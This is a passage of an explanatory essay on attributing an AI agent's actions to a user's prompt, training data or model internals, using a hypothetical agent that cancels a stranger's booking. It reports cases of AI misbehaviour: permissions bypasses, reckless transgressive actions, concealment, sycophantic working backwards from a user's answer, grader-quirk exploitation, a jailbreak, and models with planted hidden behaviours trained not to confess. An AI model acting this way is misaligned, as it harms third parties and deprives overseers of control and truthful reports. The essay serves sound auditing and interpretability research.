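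*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared attention with the effects of deleting sentences from yes-or-no questions. Average attention in one open model typically accounted for about 0.5% of the variation in deletion effects in another. Attention patterns were very similar across models, so an expert could present a stable, reproducible attention map that was almost unrelated to the cause of the model's output.

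Researchers still disagree about whether attention can explain a model's output. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes a long dispute in which one side showed that altering attention often barely changes a prediction, and the other replied that this doesn't rule out an explanatory role. *AttnTrace* (2025) reports that a method based on attention traced outputs to their sources significantly better than earlier methods. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) presents a method that learns which parts of a model's attention predict the effects of deleting parts of the prompt. It roughly matches the quality of much slower methods, but deletion remains the standard it learns from.

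### Long agent transcripts

An agent's action may follow dozens of steps, and researchers have adapted removal to cope with this. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, reveal the transcript to the model one step at a time and record how much each step raises the log-probability of the action:

gain of step i = log p(action | steps 1 to i) − log p(action | steps 1 to i − 1)

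Qian and colleagues then delete sentences one by one within the steps that gained most. In one case, a customer asked for an update on a late parcel and the agent issued a refund. The method traced the refund to a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings. A finding like this would clear a user, but they built only eight cases, too few to show much about how often the method is right.

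Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results from a larger test in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*. They collected 1,351 agent transcripts and labelled the main cause of an action in each. Leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause first in 54% of cases, and a step-by-step method similar to the one Qian and colleagues used did so in 37%. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out succeeded in 85% of cases when the cause came immediately before the action, but in only 37% when it came earlier. Language models produced the labels, with human review, and Chen and colleagues accept that some transcripts allow other explanations.

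Much of that drop probably occurs because the agent repeats the user's request in its own notes. After reading "Move me up the list", an agent may write "I need to get him a higher place" and plan around that sentence, so deleting the user's message changes little. The same message could score very high if the agent acted at once, or near zero if it wrote a long plan first. A user's expert would want to leave the agent's notes in, and a developer's expert would want to delete them along with the message. Deleting both better tests what the message contributed to the whole run, because leaving the notes in tests only its direct effect on the last step.

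An action can also have several sources. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cancels a flight reservation. The decision to cancel rests on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the customer's first request. The paper's method therefore takes a specific question, such as which policy governed the action, and ranks the steps for that question.

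Their method uses gradients from small open models, and with two of the three models they tried, it ranked the right step first much more often than removal did. This doesn't show that gradients measure cause, because the right answers were annotations of where the basis for an action first appeared in the log. Liu and colleagues explicitly distinguish that from what caused the action inside the acting model. Their complete system found the right source 64.5% of the time, against 60.4% for the best frontier model they compared it with. Expert testimony based on a system that is wrong in more than a third of cases would be hard to defend under cross-examination.

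Even a perfect influence score wouldn't show what the user authorised. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied security filters that block an agent's action when outside text influenced it more than the user's request did. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice, whose account number appears either in the request or in the result of a legitimate lookup. In all 24 matched cases like this, moving the needed detail from the request to the lookup result made the authorised action look more like an attack. On average, this harmless move shifted the score more than changing the action to an unauthorised one, such as paying Mallory.

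The gym's website presumably supplied the stranger's booking number, so it might also score highly, though the gym never asked for a cancellation. Similarly, a high score for Andrew's message would show that the message influenced the act, but not that the message entailed it.

Outsiders often can't compute these scores. The version of removal that takes little compute needs the probability of the recorded output, and Chlenski and colleagues note that users can't get probabilities from the Claude and GPT-5 families. An open model could stand in for the closed one, but this works poorly. Open and closed models usually gave similar answers, with a median r² of 0.67 (1 would be perfect agreement), but agreed less on which sentences mattered, with a median of 0.40. An expert working for Andrew would have to rerun the model in full many times for each deletion, or ask Anthropic for the probabilities.

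### Scoring the training data

For training data, the corresponding question is how the probability of an action would differ if the developer had left a given example out of training. Retraining a large model once per example is impractical, so researchers estimate the difference with an *influence function*, a tool from statistics.

Let θ be the weights of the trained model, and let L(z, θ) be the loss on training example z, which measures how badly the model predicts it. Let f(θ) be the log-probability of the act, given the prompt. The influence of z is the rate at which f would change if training gave z slightly more weight:

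I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- ∇L(z, θ) lists how the loss on the example responds to each weight. Training moves the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign.
- H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over all the training data. It measures how strongly the data as a whole resist a change to the weights. Multiplying by its inverse lets the example have more effect where resistance is low.
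- ∇f(θ) lists how the log-probability of the act responds to each weight.

A positive score means that giving the example more weight would make the act more likely. With n training examples, deleting this one would change f by about −I(z)/n.

The obstacle is the size of H, which has 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion weights. One common approximation treats each layer of the network separately and assumes that the signals entering a layer vary independently of the error signals coming back. Two much smaller matrices can then replace the layer's part of H. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces the number of entries from about 280 trillion to 34 million. Investigators still need a gradient for every candidate example, so they usually shortlist examples first.

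The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss and that the change is small. Large models satisfy neither assumption exactly, so a score is only an estimate of what retraining would do.

A high score means that the example probably made the model more likely to act as it did. The example need not resemble the act. For instance, a story about somebody who never gives up might make the model more likely to pester a booking system. Deleting the example might not make a noticeable difference, because thousands of similar examples may have the same effect. The score also doesn't show why the example was in the training set.

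### Removing the data and training again

The best check on such scores is to change the data and retrain the model. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, did this for OLMo 2, a family of open models whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are public. It studied a fault that arose by accident, whereas earlier tests of such methods mostly used data that researchers had poisoned.

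The fault appeared during the 7-billion-weight model's *preference training*, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to favour the accepted one over the rejected one. Before this stage, the model generally refused harmful requests. Afterwards, it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction. For example, a user might ask for a message of no more than 50 words that spreads lies about a rival business. Without the word limit, the model refused this request both before and after preference training.

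Goodfire's method isn't an influence function. It compares internal measurements of the model, taking the average difference between a compliant answer and a refusal as a direction, and ranks training pairs by how closely their accepted and rejected answers differ in the same direction. The top pairs were mostly harmful or explicit requests where the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused. Goodfire then altered the set of 378,000 pairs in three ways, retrained each time and tested the results on 120 new prompts:

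| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove the output of the four worst of the 20 models that generated the data | 84% |

The 63% figure is the smallest, but it is the best evidence of the fault's origin. Swapping the answers adds thousands of new examples of refusal, which might reduce harmful responses wherever the fault came from. Removing four models' output also discards whatever else they contributed. When Goodfire removed the same number of pairs using rankings from a gradient-based method or from a language model acting as judge, the fault shrank less. Those two methods did better when Goodfire removed only the smallest batch of pairs, so which method works best depends on how much data one removes.

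The fault also shows how prompt attribution can mislead. Deleting "no more than 50 words" would restore the refusal, so a removal test would give the word limit a high score. But the word limit has this effect only because of the preference training, and nobody would blame a user for asking for a short answer. The user is still responsible for the harmful request.

Goodfire thinks many of the top pairs were mislabelled, and the lowest-ranked pairs trained the opposite behaviour, with refusals accepted and compliance rejected. This looks more like inconsistent data than a policy, so it doesn't show that the developer wanted the model to comply. The finding would be more useful to a plaintiff arguing negligence than to one arguing intent. Ranking the whole dataset took about 12 hours on one high-end chip and cost about $30, so a developer would find it hard to argue that checking was too expensive.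 The developer could say it didn't know which behaviour to look for, since the method starts from examples of that behaviour, but this excuse is weaker after the first complaint.

### Comparing checkpoints

A simpler approach is to test the model before and after each stage of training, without examining individual training examples. If a behaviour is absent before a stage and common afterwards, that stage produced it. Goodfire used this method to find the stage that caused the fault in OLMo 2 before searching the data. OpenAI provided the same kind of evidence when it reported that attempts to cheat became more frequent during a training run.

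Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a *behavioural shift* as occurring when the measured rate of a behaviour changes by more than a set threshold from one checkpoint to the next. In their example, a medical assistant recommends urgent care in 80% of emergencies at first, 90% after further training and 20% after another change. With a threshold of 50 percentage points, only the drop from 90% to 20% counts as a shift.

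They also ask for controls that a court would recognise. Each checkpoint should be tested on the same prompts, and the result should hold when those prompts are reworded. A placebo, such as an equally long round of training without the suspect data, would show whether any further training would have had the same effect. Checkpoints saved during the training stage can then narrow down when the behaviour began.

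As with other reruns, finding no cancellations doesn't prove that the rate is zero. An early checkpoint may also be unable to find the flaw. Investigators could avoid this second problem by starting each checkpoint from the point in Andrew's transcript where the agent had already found the flaw, so that the test measures what the model does with it.

The most thorough public example is Šekrst's *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), which traced statements models make about themselves, such as denials that they are conscious, through two open model families, Pythia and OLMo 2. The study covered 66 pretraining checkpoints, three post-training stages of OLMo 2, about 90,000 generated continuations and four bodies of training text. Šekrst's larger purpose was to decide when such statements count as testimony, but the method would suit any recurring behaviour.

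Šekrst counted how often the phrases occurred in the training text and examined how the models behaved at each stage. The standard denial was almost absent from the enormous pretraining text but common in the small, curated set of example dialogues used in the next stage. Training on those dialogues made first-person AI language the default, and preference training then suppressed the remaining claims to be conscious. The counts and the behaviour point to the same stages, so together they support the conclusion much more strongly than either would alone.

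Šekrst argues that pretraining text scraped from the web and curated dialogues also differ as evidence of intent, because nobody can say why a particular sentence is in the scraped text, while every sentence in the dialogues reflects a decision. This distinction is useful, but a developer can choose to include a dataset without approving each item in it, as the apparently mislabelled pairs in OLMo 2 suggest. A written guideline asking for denials, or for agents that never give up, would be much better evidence of what the developer intended.

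Saying that training "installed" a behavior can mean that it taught the model how to do something or that it made the model likely to do it. When Šekrst asked a tuned model for its diary, it described an ordinary human day. When asked to write as a fictional AI, the same model produced AI-style content in 12 of 25 entries, so it could already write that way but didn't by default. Similarly, pretraining may teach a model how booking systems fail, while later training makes it likely to exploit those failures. For a dispute about Andrew's agent, the stage that changed what the model tends to do matters more than the stage that gave it the knowledge.

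Prompt format can also confound comparisons between checkpoints. Chat models receive conversations with hidden markers showing who is speaking. When Šekrst left these out, the tuned models largely went back to behaving as they had before post-training. Removing the markers had a larger effect than any rewording of the question. A base model has never learned these markers, so comparing it with a post-trained checkpoint can't hold everything constant. Testing each checkpoint with and without the markers would at least show how much of the difference they explain.

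Šekrst studied small models, with 410 million to 1.4 billion weights, and thinks each model family needs its own study. The trace was possible only because the developers had published the training data and versions of the models from different stages of training. Outsiders can test the finished version of a closed model such as Claude but not the earlier versions, so only the developer can establish which stage made the agent willing to cancel a stranger's booking.

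The developer's side of the test takes fairly little compute if the developer has kept its checkpoints, because it can run them on the recorded transcript without training anything new. Retraining without the suspect data would take far more, and a court might reasonably not demand it. If a developer kept the checkpoints and declined to run them, the adverse inference that Gervais and Nay propose would be easier to justify than if nobody could have run the test.

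## Looking inside the model

Comparing checkpoints can show which stage of training made a behaviour common, but not how the model got from Andrew's message to the cancellation. Interpretability researchers try to trace those steps by measuring the model's computation. The developer would have a better argument if the decisive step depended on something in the message, and the user would have a better one if it depended on a tendency that is active whatever the user writes.

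Investigators can take these measurements long after the event. Rerunning a model on a recorded transcript reproduces its internal states, apart from small rounding differences, so investigators don't need the original random seed. But they do need the model's weights and the full text the model received, which OpenClaw doesn't save. For a closed model such as Claude, the developer has to take the measurements or let somebody else do it.

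### What researchers can measure

A language model splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, for every token. Within a layer, attention moves information from one token to another, and units called *neurons* process it at each token.

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to detect one concept in a model's activations. To build a deception probe, researchers collect activations h from honest and deceptive answers. They then find weights w and a constant b that make the score w·h + b high for the deceptive answers and low for the honest ones. They can compute this score for every token in a new transcript. A high score means the activation resembles those from the deceptive answers, though perhaps only because the text shares their subject matter.

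With a *sparse autoencoder*, researchers don't have to choose the concept in advance. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder instead rewrites each activation as a sum of *features*:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f is the strength of that feature at this token. Nearly all the strengths are zero, which is what "sparse" means. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, and often have a language model write the label.

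Probes and features show at most that a concept is present, and a concept can be present without affecting what the model does. Researchers test for an effect with *activation patching*, copying some activations from one run into another to see whether the output changes.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gives an example with small open models. To answer one riddle about *The Lion King*, the model has to think of Simba before it can reach the answer, Scar. Yavuz ran the model on a simpler question whose answer is Simba, then copied the values of 12 neurons from that run into the riddle run, and the model changed its answer to Simba. Across three models and 32 such tests, copying the values of 12 selected neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 tests, while copying those of 12 random neurons did so in none.

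The result depends heavily on the choice of replacement values. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from questions about other capitals had almost no effect, because the values hardly varied from question to question. The model relied on a steady signal from these neurons, and Yavuz found no evidence that the signal carried information about any particular capital.

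An expert in Andrew's case could make the same mistake by switching off a group of neurons, seeing the cancellation disappear and testifying that the group carried Andrew's instruction. To check this, the expert could replace those neurons' values with their values from a run with a milder message. If the agent still cancelled the booking, the neurons didn't carry what distinguished Andrew's instruction from the milder message. If the cancellation disappeared, the expert would still have to rule out the possibility that the replacement had simply disrupted the model. In the riddle experiment, values from an unrelated riddle also removed most of the model's preference for the right answer.

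*Attribution graphs* are the most ambitious of these methods. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model:

1. They trained a replacement for the model's neurons, made of 30 million features that approximately reproduce what the neurons do.
2. They ran a prompt through it, reusing the original model's attention patterns. They added "error nodes" for whatever the replacement failed to reproduce.
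3. They computed how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token of the output.
4. They removed weak connections and grouped related features by hand, which left a diagram small enough to read.
5. They suppressed groups of features in the original model to see whether the output changed as the diagram predicted.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement, so it only provides hypotheses about the real model.

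### An answer that came from the user

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to work out cos(23423), which it can't calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote out working in which the cosine came to 0.8, and arrived at the user's answer.

In the attribution graph, features for the user's suggested answer, 4, and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 fed into features for dividing by 5, which led to 0.8. The model had worked backwards from the suggested answer to find an intermediate value that would produce it. For a similar problem that the model could solve, the square root of 0.64, the graph showed a real calculation.

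Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed each group of features in turn. Suppressing any group weakened the groups that came after it, and suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model's response away from 0.8. Their technique guarantees that certain effects inside the model will match the graph, so some of this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They consider changes in the model's output the best check.

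They also changed the user's suggested answer. The model's working on the cosine problem consistently ended at the suggested number, but on the square-root problem it reached the right answer every time.

This is about as clear as internal evidence of origin gets, but anyone with access to the model could have run the last test without looking inside it, by changing the hint and checking whether the answer changed to match. The graph also showed that the model used the hint by dividing 4 by 5. That helps in judging whether its written working was honest, but changing the hint was enough to show that the answer came from the user.

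The graph also doesn't show why the model reasoned backwards from the user's number when nobody asked it to, and a dispute between user and developer would depend on that. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features for using hints or for sycophancy made the model attend to the suggestion, but they can't confirm this because their method doesn't trace what causes attention patterns. A developer could present the graph as proof that the answer came from the user, even though the graph omits the model's tendency to adopt a user's answer, which presumably came from training.

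Attribution graphs also can't directly explain why something didn't happen. Lindsey and colleagues studied a trick that got the model to spell out "bomb" from the initials of other words and begin giving instructions for making one. The graph showed how the model produced the word, but not why its usual refusal didn't start. They had to compare it with the graph for a direct request, and guessed that the model hadn't yet connected the bomb with the request for instructions. When they tested this by activating a "make a bomb" feature early, the model could refuse at once. The main question about Andrew's agent may also be why nothing stopped it.

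Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. They also had a clear idea of what they would find in the cosine problem before they looked. An investigator with an unfamiliar transcript would probably do worse.

The same work includes an example of behaviour that came from training. Other researchers had trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in its training by exploiting their supposed quirks. One was giving higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these quirks that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one when they gave the model the same sentences without the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability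 of the model adding such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

A feature that is active in every conversation and causes the act when the user hasn't asked for it would be good evidence against a developer. But in this case the researchers knew the model had a planted goal. A larger test was needed to find out whether such tools work on ordinary behaviour that nobody planted.

### Do the readings help anyone predict the model?

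Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran that test in August 2026. They reasoned that a good explanation should help people predict what the model would do if something in the prompt changed. Their system, CHIVE, produces cases with known answers in four steps:

1. *Sample.* It runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
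2. *Screen.* A second model reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. *Investigate.* An AI agent makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, one at a time, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each.
4. *Verify.* A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 explained a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function could return. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, the model made the error in 1 of 30. The original names had caused the error because the function doesn't treat "max" as a maximum. A complete investigation costs about one or two dollars, far less than a lawsuit.

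Karvonen and colleagues then turned the edits into a prediction task. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour substantially. The right answer was "yes" if the behaviour's measured rate had changed by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it had changed by 15 or less. They left out cases in between.

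Some predictors could also make up to five requests to an activation-reading tool. The three tools were a sparse autoencoder, an *activation oracle* (a model trained to answer questions about activations) and a *natural-language autoencoder* (which describes an activation in a few sentences). All three had helped in earlier tests on models with planted secrets.

The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor rated a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

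| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the transcript, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The tools didn't help with a second target model either. Karvonen and colleagues tried allowing more requests, reading more tokens, and having another model spend a night optimising how the predictor used each tool, but none of these changes helped.

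The predictors did take notice of the tools' output, but it added little to the transcript. The output nearly always mentioned the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that the edit changed, but a reader could usually see both in the transcript. It almost never identified one as the cause of the other. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output contained an explicit statement of the causal link in three cases, or 0.6%. Vaguer clues were common, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised the score by just 0.001.

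Two of their examples resemble a dispute about whether an action came from the prompt or from training. In one, a user pasted in machine-generated code, and Gemma wrongly explained an odd expression in it. The predictor at first attributed the mistake to the surrounding code. But the autoencoder's descriptions all concerned the same stock explanation and didn't mention the surrounding code, which suggested that Gemma had memorised the explanation. Gemma made the same mistake when given the expression alone, which confirmed this.

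In the other example, the autoencoder's descriptions were misleading. Gemma had to look up a channel on the streaming site Twitch, though the user hadn't named one, and it chose "xqc". The descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor attributed the choice to Gemma's general knowledge. But Gemma had copied "xqc" from the description of an unrelated tool, where it was a default value. A court that relied on the prediction would have blamed the model's training instead of the deployer's configuration.

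Supporters of these tools sometimes argue that the tools are mainly useful for suggesting explanations that other experiments can test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had done this. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Investigators may therefore get similar suggestions just by asking a language model.

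Asking the model that misbehaved offers no special advantage either. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the models improved a lot. But a different model trained on the same examples predicted the behaviour just as well, so there was no sign that a model could use private knowledge of itself.

The study excluded patching and any other intervention, because a predictor that can intervene comes close to running the experiment it is supposed to predict. So it doesn't test attribution graphs that researchers have checked by intervention. Most of the behaviours it studied were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories.

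In a summary on Anthropic's research blog, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons to keep using the tools. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer internal representation. Investigators can focus on unusually specific or surprising readings, which may be more informative than average. And no other method provides evidence about some internal states, such as a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested. These are fair points, but they all concern cases where nobody can check the reading. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on the tools are only "suggestive evidence". This admission is more credible because Anthropic relies on such tools in its safety reports and some of its staff took part in the study.

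### "The model viewed its action as legitimate"

Developers publish *system cards*, long reports on how they tested a new model, and some include statements about what the model believed. Karvonen and colleagues quote one such statement, that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic's tools also found features related to concealment and strategic manipulation in an earlier model.

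A similar statement about Andrew's agent could matter in court, because it would bear on whether his wording misled it.

These statements only describe an internal state, but people care about them because of what they imply about why the model acted. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a model viewing a bypass as legitimate is reassuring only if it wouldn't have gone ahead without that view. The table shows what three such claims imply and how investigators could test them.

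| Claim | Implied cause | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| The model viewed its bypass as legitimate | It would have held back if the bypass had seemed illegitimate | Change the facts so that the bypass is plainly illegitimate, and count how often it still occurs |
| The model knew that its cleanup code concealed misbehaviour | It wrote the code in order to conceal something | Give it the same job with nothing to conceal, and see whether it still writes the code |
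| The model was aware that its action was transgressive | It didn't act out of ignorance | State the relevant facts explicitly, and see whether the rate stays about the same |

In the first test, investigators should change the facts without adding a prohibition, because a firm order can stop an agent from acting whatever its reason for acting, as in the shutdown experiments. For Andrew's agent, they could add a line to the booking record stating that the place belongs to a real customer who plans to attend.

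Investigators could also change the internal state directly by *steering*, which means adding a direction to the model's activations or subtracting one. In a test described in Anthropic's system card, steering against the model's awareness of being graded changed how it communicated in coding tasks. Investigators could similarly weaken the representation of legitimacy and count how often the bypass still occurs. They would need a control that steers with a random direction of the same size, because any large change to the activations can disrupt the model.

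Even the descriptive part of such a claim requires a comparison with runs in which the agent behaves properly. Suppose a "transgression" feature is active in 90% of runs in which an agent oversteps. If it is also active in 60% of proper runs, perhaps because both kinds involve passwords and permissions, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. The ratio would be 18 if the feature were active in 5% of proper runs. Timing also matters, because Karvonen and colleagues note that researchers often take these readings after the model has acted, and a model that represents a past deception may not have intended to deceive.

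A reliable reading would still not show where the model's representation came from. If Andrew's agent represented the cancellation as legitimate, his message might have led it to do so, or the agent might represent every cancellation it is technically able to make as legitimate. Investigators could repeat the reading with a milder message. If the representation stayed the same, Andrew's wording did not cause it.

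### Error rates from planted habits

To measure how often a method is wrong, researchers need cases where they know the right answer. One way to create such cases is to train a known behaviour into a model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They implanted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

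An investigator agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools.

With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The three best tools raised this to between 52% and 58%. They used a helper model to write many varied prompts, for example by supplying the first words of the target's answer, and did not look inside the target. Tools that read or altered activations did worse. They raised the average success rate on some of the easier models from 40% to 47%, but sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. Steering towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22%.

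Some tools produced useful evidence that the investigator failed to use. It called them too rarely, couldn't tell the useful evidence from the noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A better investigator might learn more from the same tools.

These measured error rates are high. The best tool missed the planted behaviour in 42% of attempts, even with ten guesses, and an expert witness would usually have to commit to one. A court would also want to know how often a method reports a planted behaviour in a model that has none. AuditBench can't measure this, because all 56 of its models have one. It tests whether an investigator can find a model's general habit, not whether that habit caused a particular act.

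The success rates depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained with descriptive documents, but much less often on those trained with example conversations. It is therefore doubtful whether any of these rates would apply to habits that arise in ordinary training.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a specific reason for doubt. The study compared 33 models, each trained on one narrow subject, with their versions from before that training. It measured the average difference in activations on the first five tokens of random web pages unrelated to the subject. This difference alone often revealed what the training had been about. Adding it to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking made the model mention cakes in unrelated answers.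 Compared with an AI investigator that could only chat with the models, one with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

A planted habit can therefore stand out as a concept that is active for no apparent reason, and a tool that lists active concepts will find it. Karvonen and colleagues think this is why such tools did well on planted secrets and failed on natural behaviour. Natural behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt, so the concept behind it doesn't look out of place.

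Mixing ordinary text into the narrow training data removed most of the trace, though it sometimes also weakened the habit. A blind test of whether investigators can tell prompted habits from trained ones should therefore use mixed data to train the habits. It should also include some agents with no habit.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

More than one internal explanation of the same behaviour may pass every test. Researchers often speak of finding "the" *circuit*, meaning the part of the network that is supposed to account for a behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation meets the field's own criteria, a property statisticians call *identifiability*.

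Researchers trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly and, on average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as simple logical steps. Larger versions of the network had more explanations.

Those were toy networks, but similar results have since appeared in real language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for circuits that work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. They penalised the search for reusing connections it had already chosen. The search found two circuits that each did the task with 100% accuracy but shared only 4.1% of their connections. They conclude that a circuit is one of many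 valid accounts of how the model does a task, not the only mechanism.

The instability also appears when researchers aren't looking for alternatives. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes in the data or settings lead to very different circuits. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how this would affect the descriptions that EU law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to give of how their systems work. Mahale imagined two competent analysts filing such a description for the same model.

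Mahale ran 15,840 versions of an analysis of GPT-2 on the same task, using only settings from published work. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed rule turned each one into a short statement about which layers mattered and how widely the work was spread. The chance that two analyses give different statements is

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

where N is the number of analyses, n is the number that give a particular statement, and the sum runs over all the statements. F came to 73.2%. The two most common statements contradicted each other, since 41% of analyses attributed the behaviour to widely spread activity in early layers and 28% to a few components in late layers. When Mahale fixed the most influential setting, F was still 59%. Under the most forgiving comparison, which fixed the size of the circuit and considered only the layers, it was 27%.

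Mahale proposes that such evidence be filed only if the most common statement accounts for at least a set share of defensible analyses. The most common statement here accounted for 41%, far below 80%, the lowest share Mahale considered. Circuits of a given size did agree with each other more often than random ones, so they weren't meaningless. Mahale tested one small model on one task, so the figures may not hold for larger models.

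*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tested five models and found that circuits made of large components were consistent from one example to the next, but disabling one task's circuit harmed an unrelated task about as much as the task itself. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their task but varied from example to example. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that several standard methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An expert who relies on a method should at least show that it finds nothing in such a network. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes a partial remedy by guaranteeing that a circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the data used to find it.

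Having several explanations that fit the same behaviour is less of a problem when asking where an action came from than when asking how the model produced it. In the cosine problem, it wouldn't matter if a second expert found a different set of neurons, as long as suppressing the user's 4 still changed the answer. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if each predicts and controls the behaviour.

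Experts could disagree about who caused an action if alternative circuits begin in different places. Suppose one route to the cancellation runs from Andrew's message and another from the system prompt, and either is enough to cause it. An expert who finds only the first would blame Andrew, while one who finds only the second would blame whoever wrote the system prompt. Yavuz found that alternative circuits are common even within a group of 12 neurons. In 17 of 28 tests, two sets with no neurons in common could each change the model's answer alone. This happened more often when the model was less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz noticed the pattern only after seeing some of the results. An expert who reports a circuit should therefore also search for others and report that search.

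### Does the evidence have to be behavioural?

Some researchers doubt that better tools would settle the matter, because the people who have to act on the evidence may not trust it. Ryan Greenblatt makes this case in Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*. The argument concerns models that secretly work against their developers, and it runs roughly as follows:

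1. Evidence that a model is dangerous is most useful if it leads to a strong response, such as withdrawing the model.
2. A strong response requires convincing many people, most of whom don't study model internals.
3. Sometimes internal evidence would be all there is, because the model hasn't yet done anything wrong or because nobody can understand why its action was harmful.
4. In those cases, people won't take costly action on the strength of a reading, even if theory and experiments support the method extremely well.
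5. Convincing evidence therefore has to rest at least partly on behaviour that people can understand.

The argument in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* depends most on its fourth premise. A critic in the published discussion complained that Greenblatt mostly asserted this premise, and suggested looking at how governments came to act on tobacco or ozone-depleting chemicals. Greenblatt agreed that the essay should have argued the point at more length.

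Another reply compared internal readings to an EEG, which records electrical activity in the brain. Doctors sometimes treat a patient because of an EEG even when there are no outward symptoms, since experience has linked certain patterns to illness. People could come to trust a deception probe in the same way if its readings reliably matched visible deception. Greenblatt agreed that a good track record would make later readings more convincing, but perhaps not by much unless the record included many cases from models in public use. No activation-reading tool has such a record, and the CHIVE results suggest that building one may be hard.

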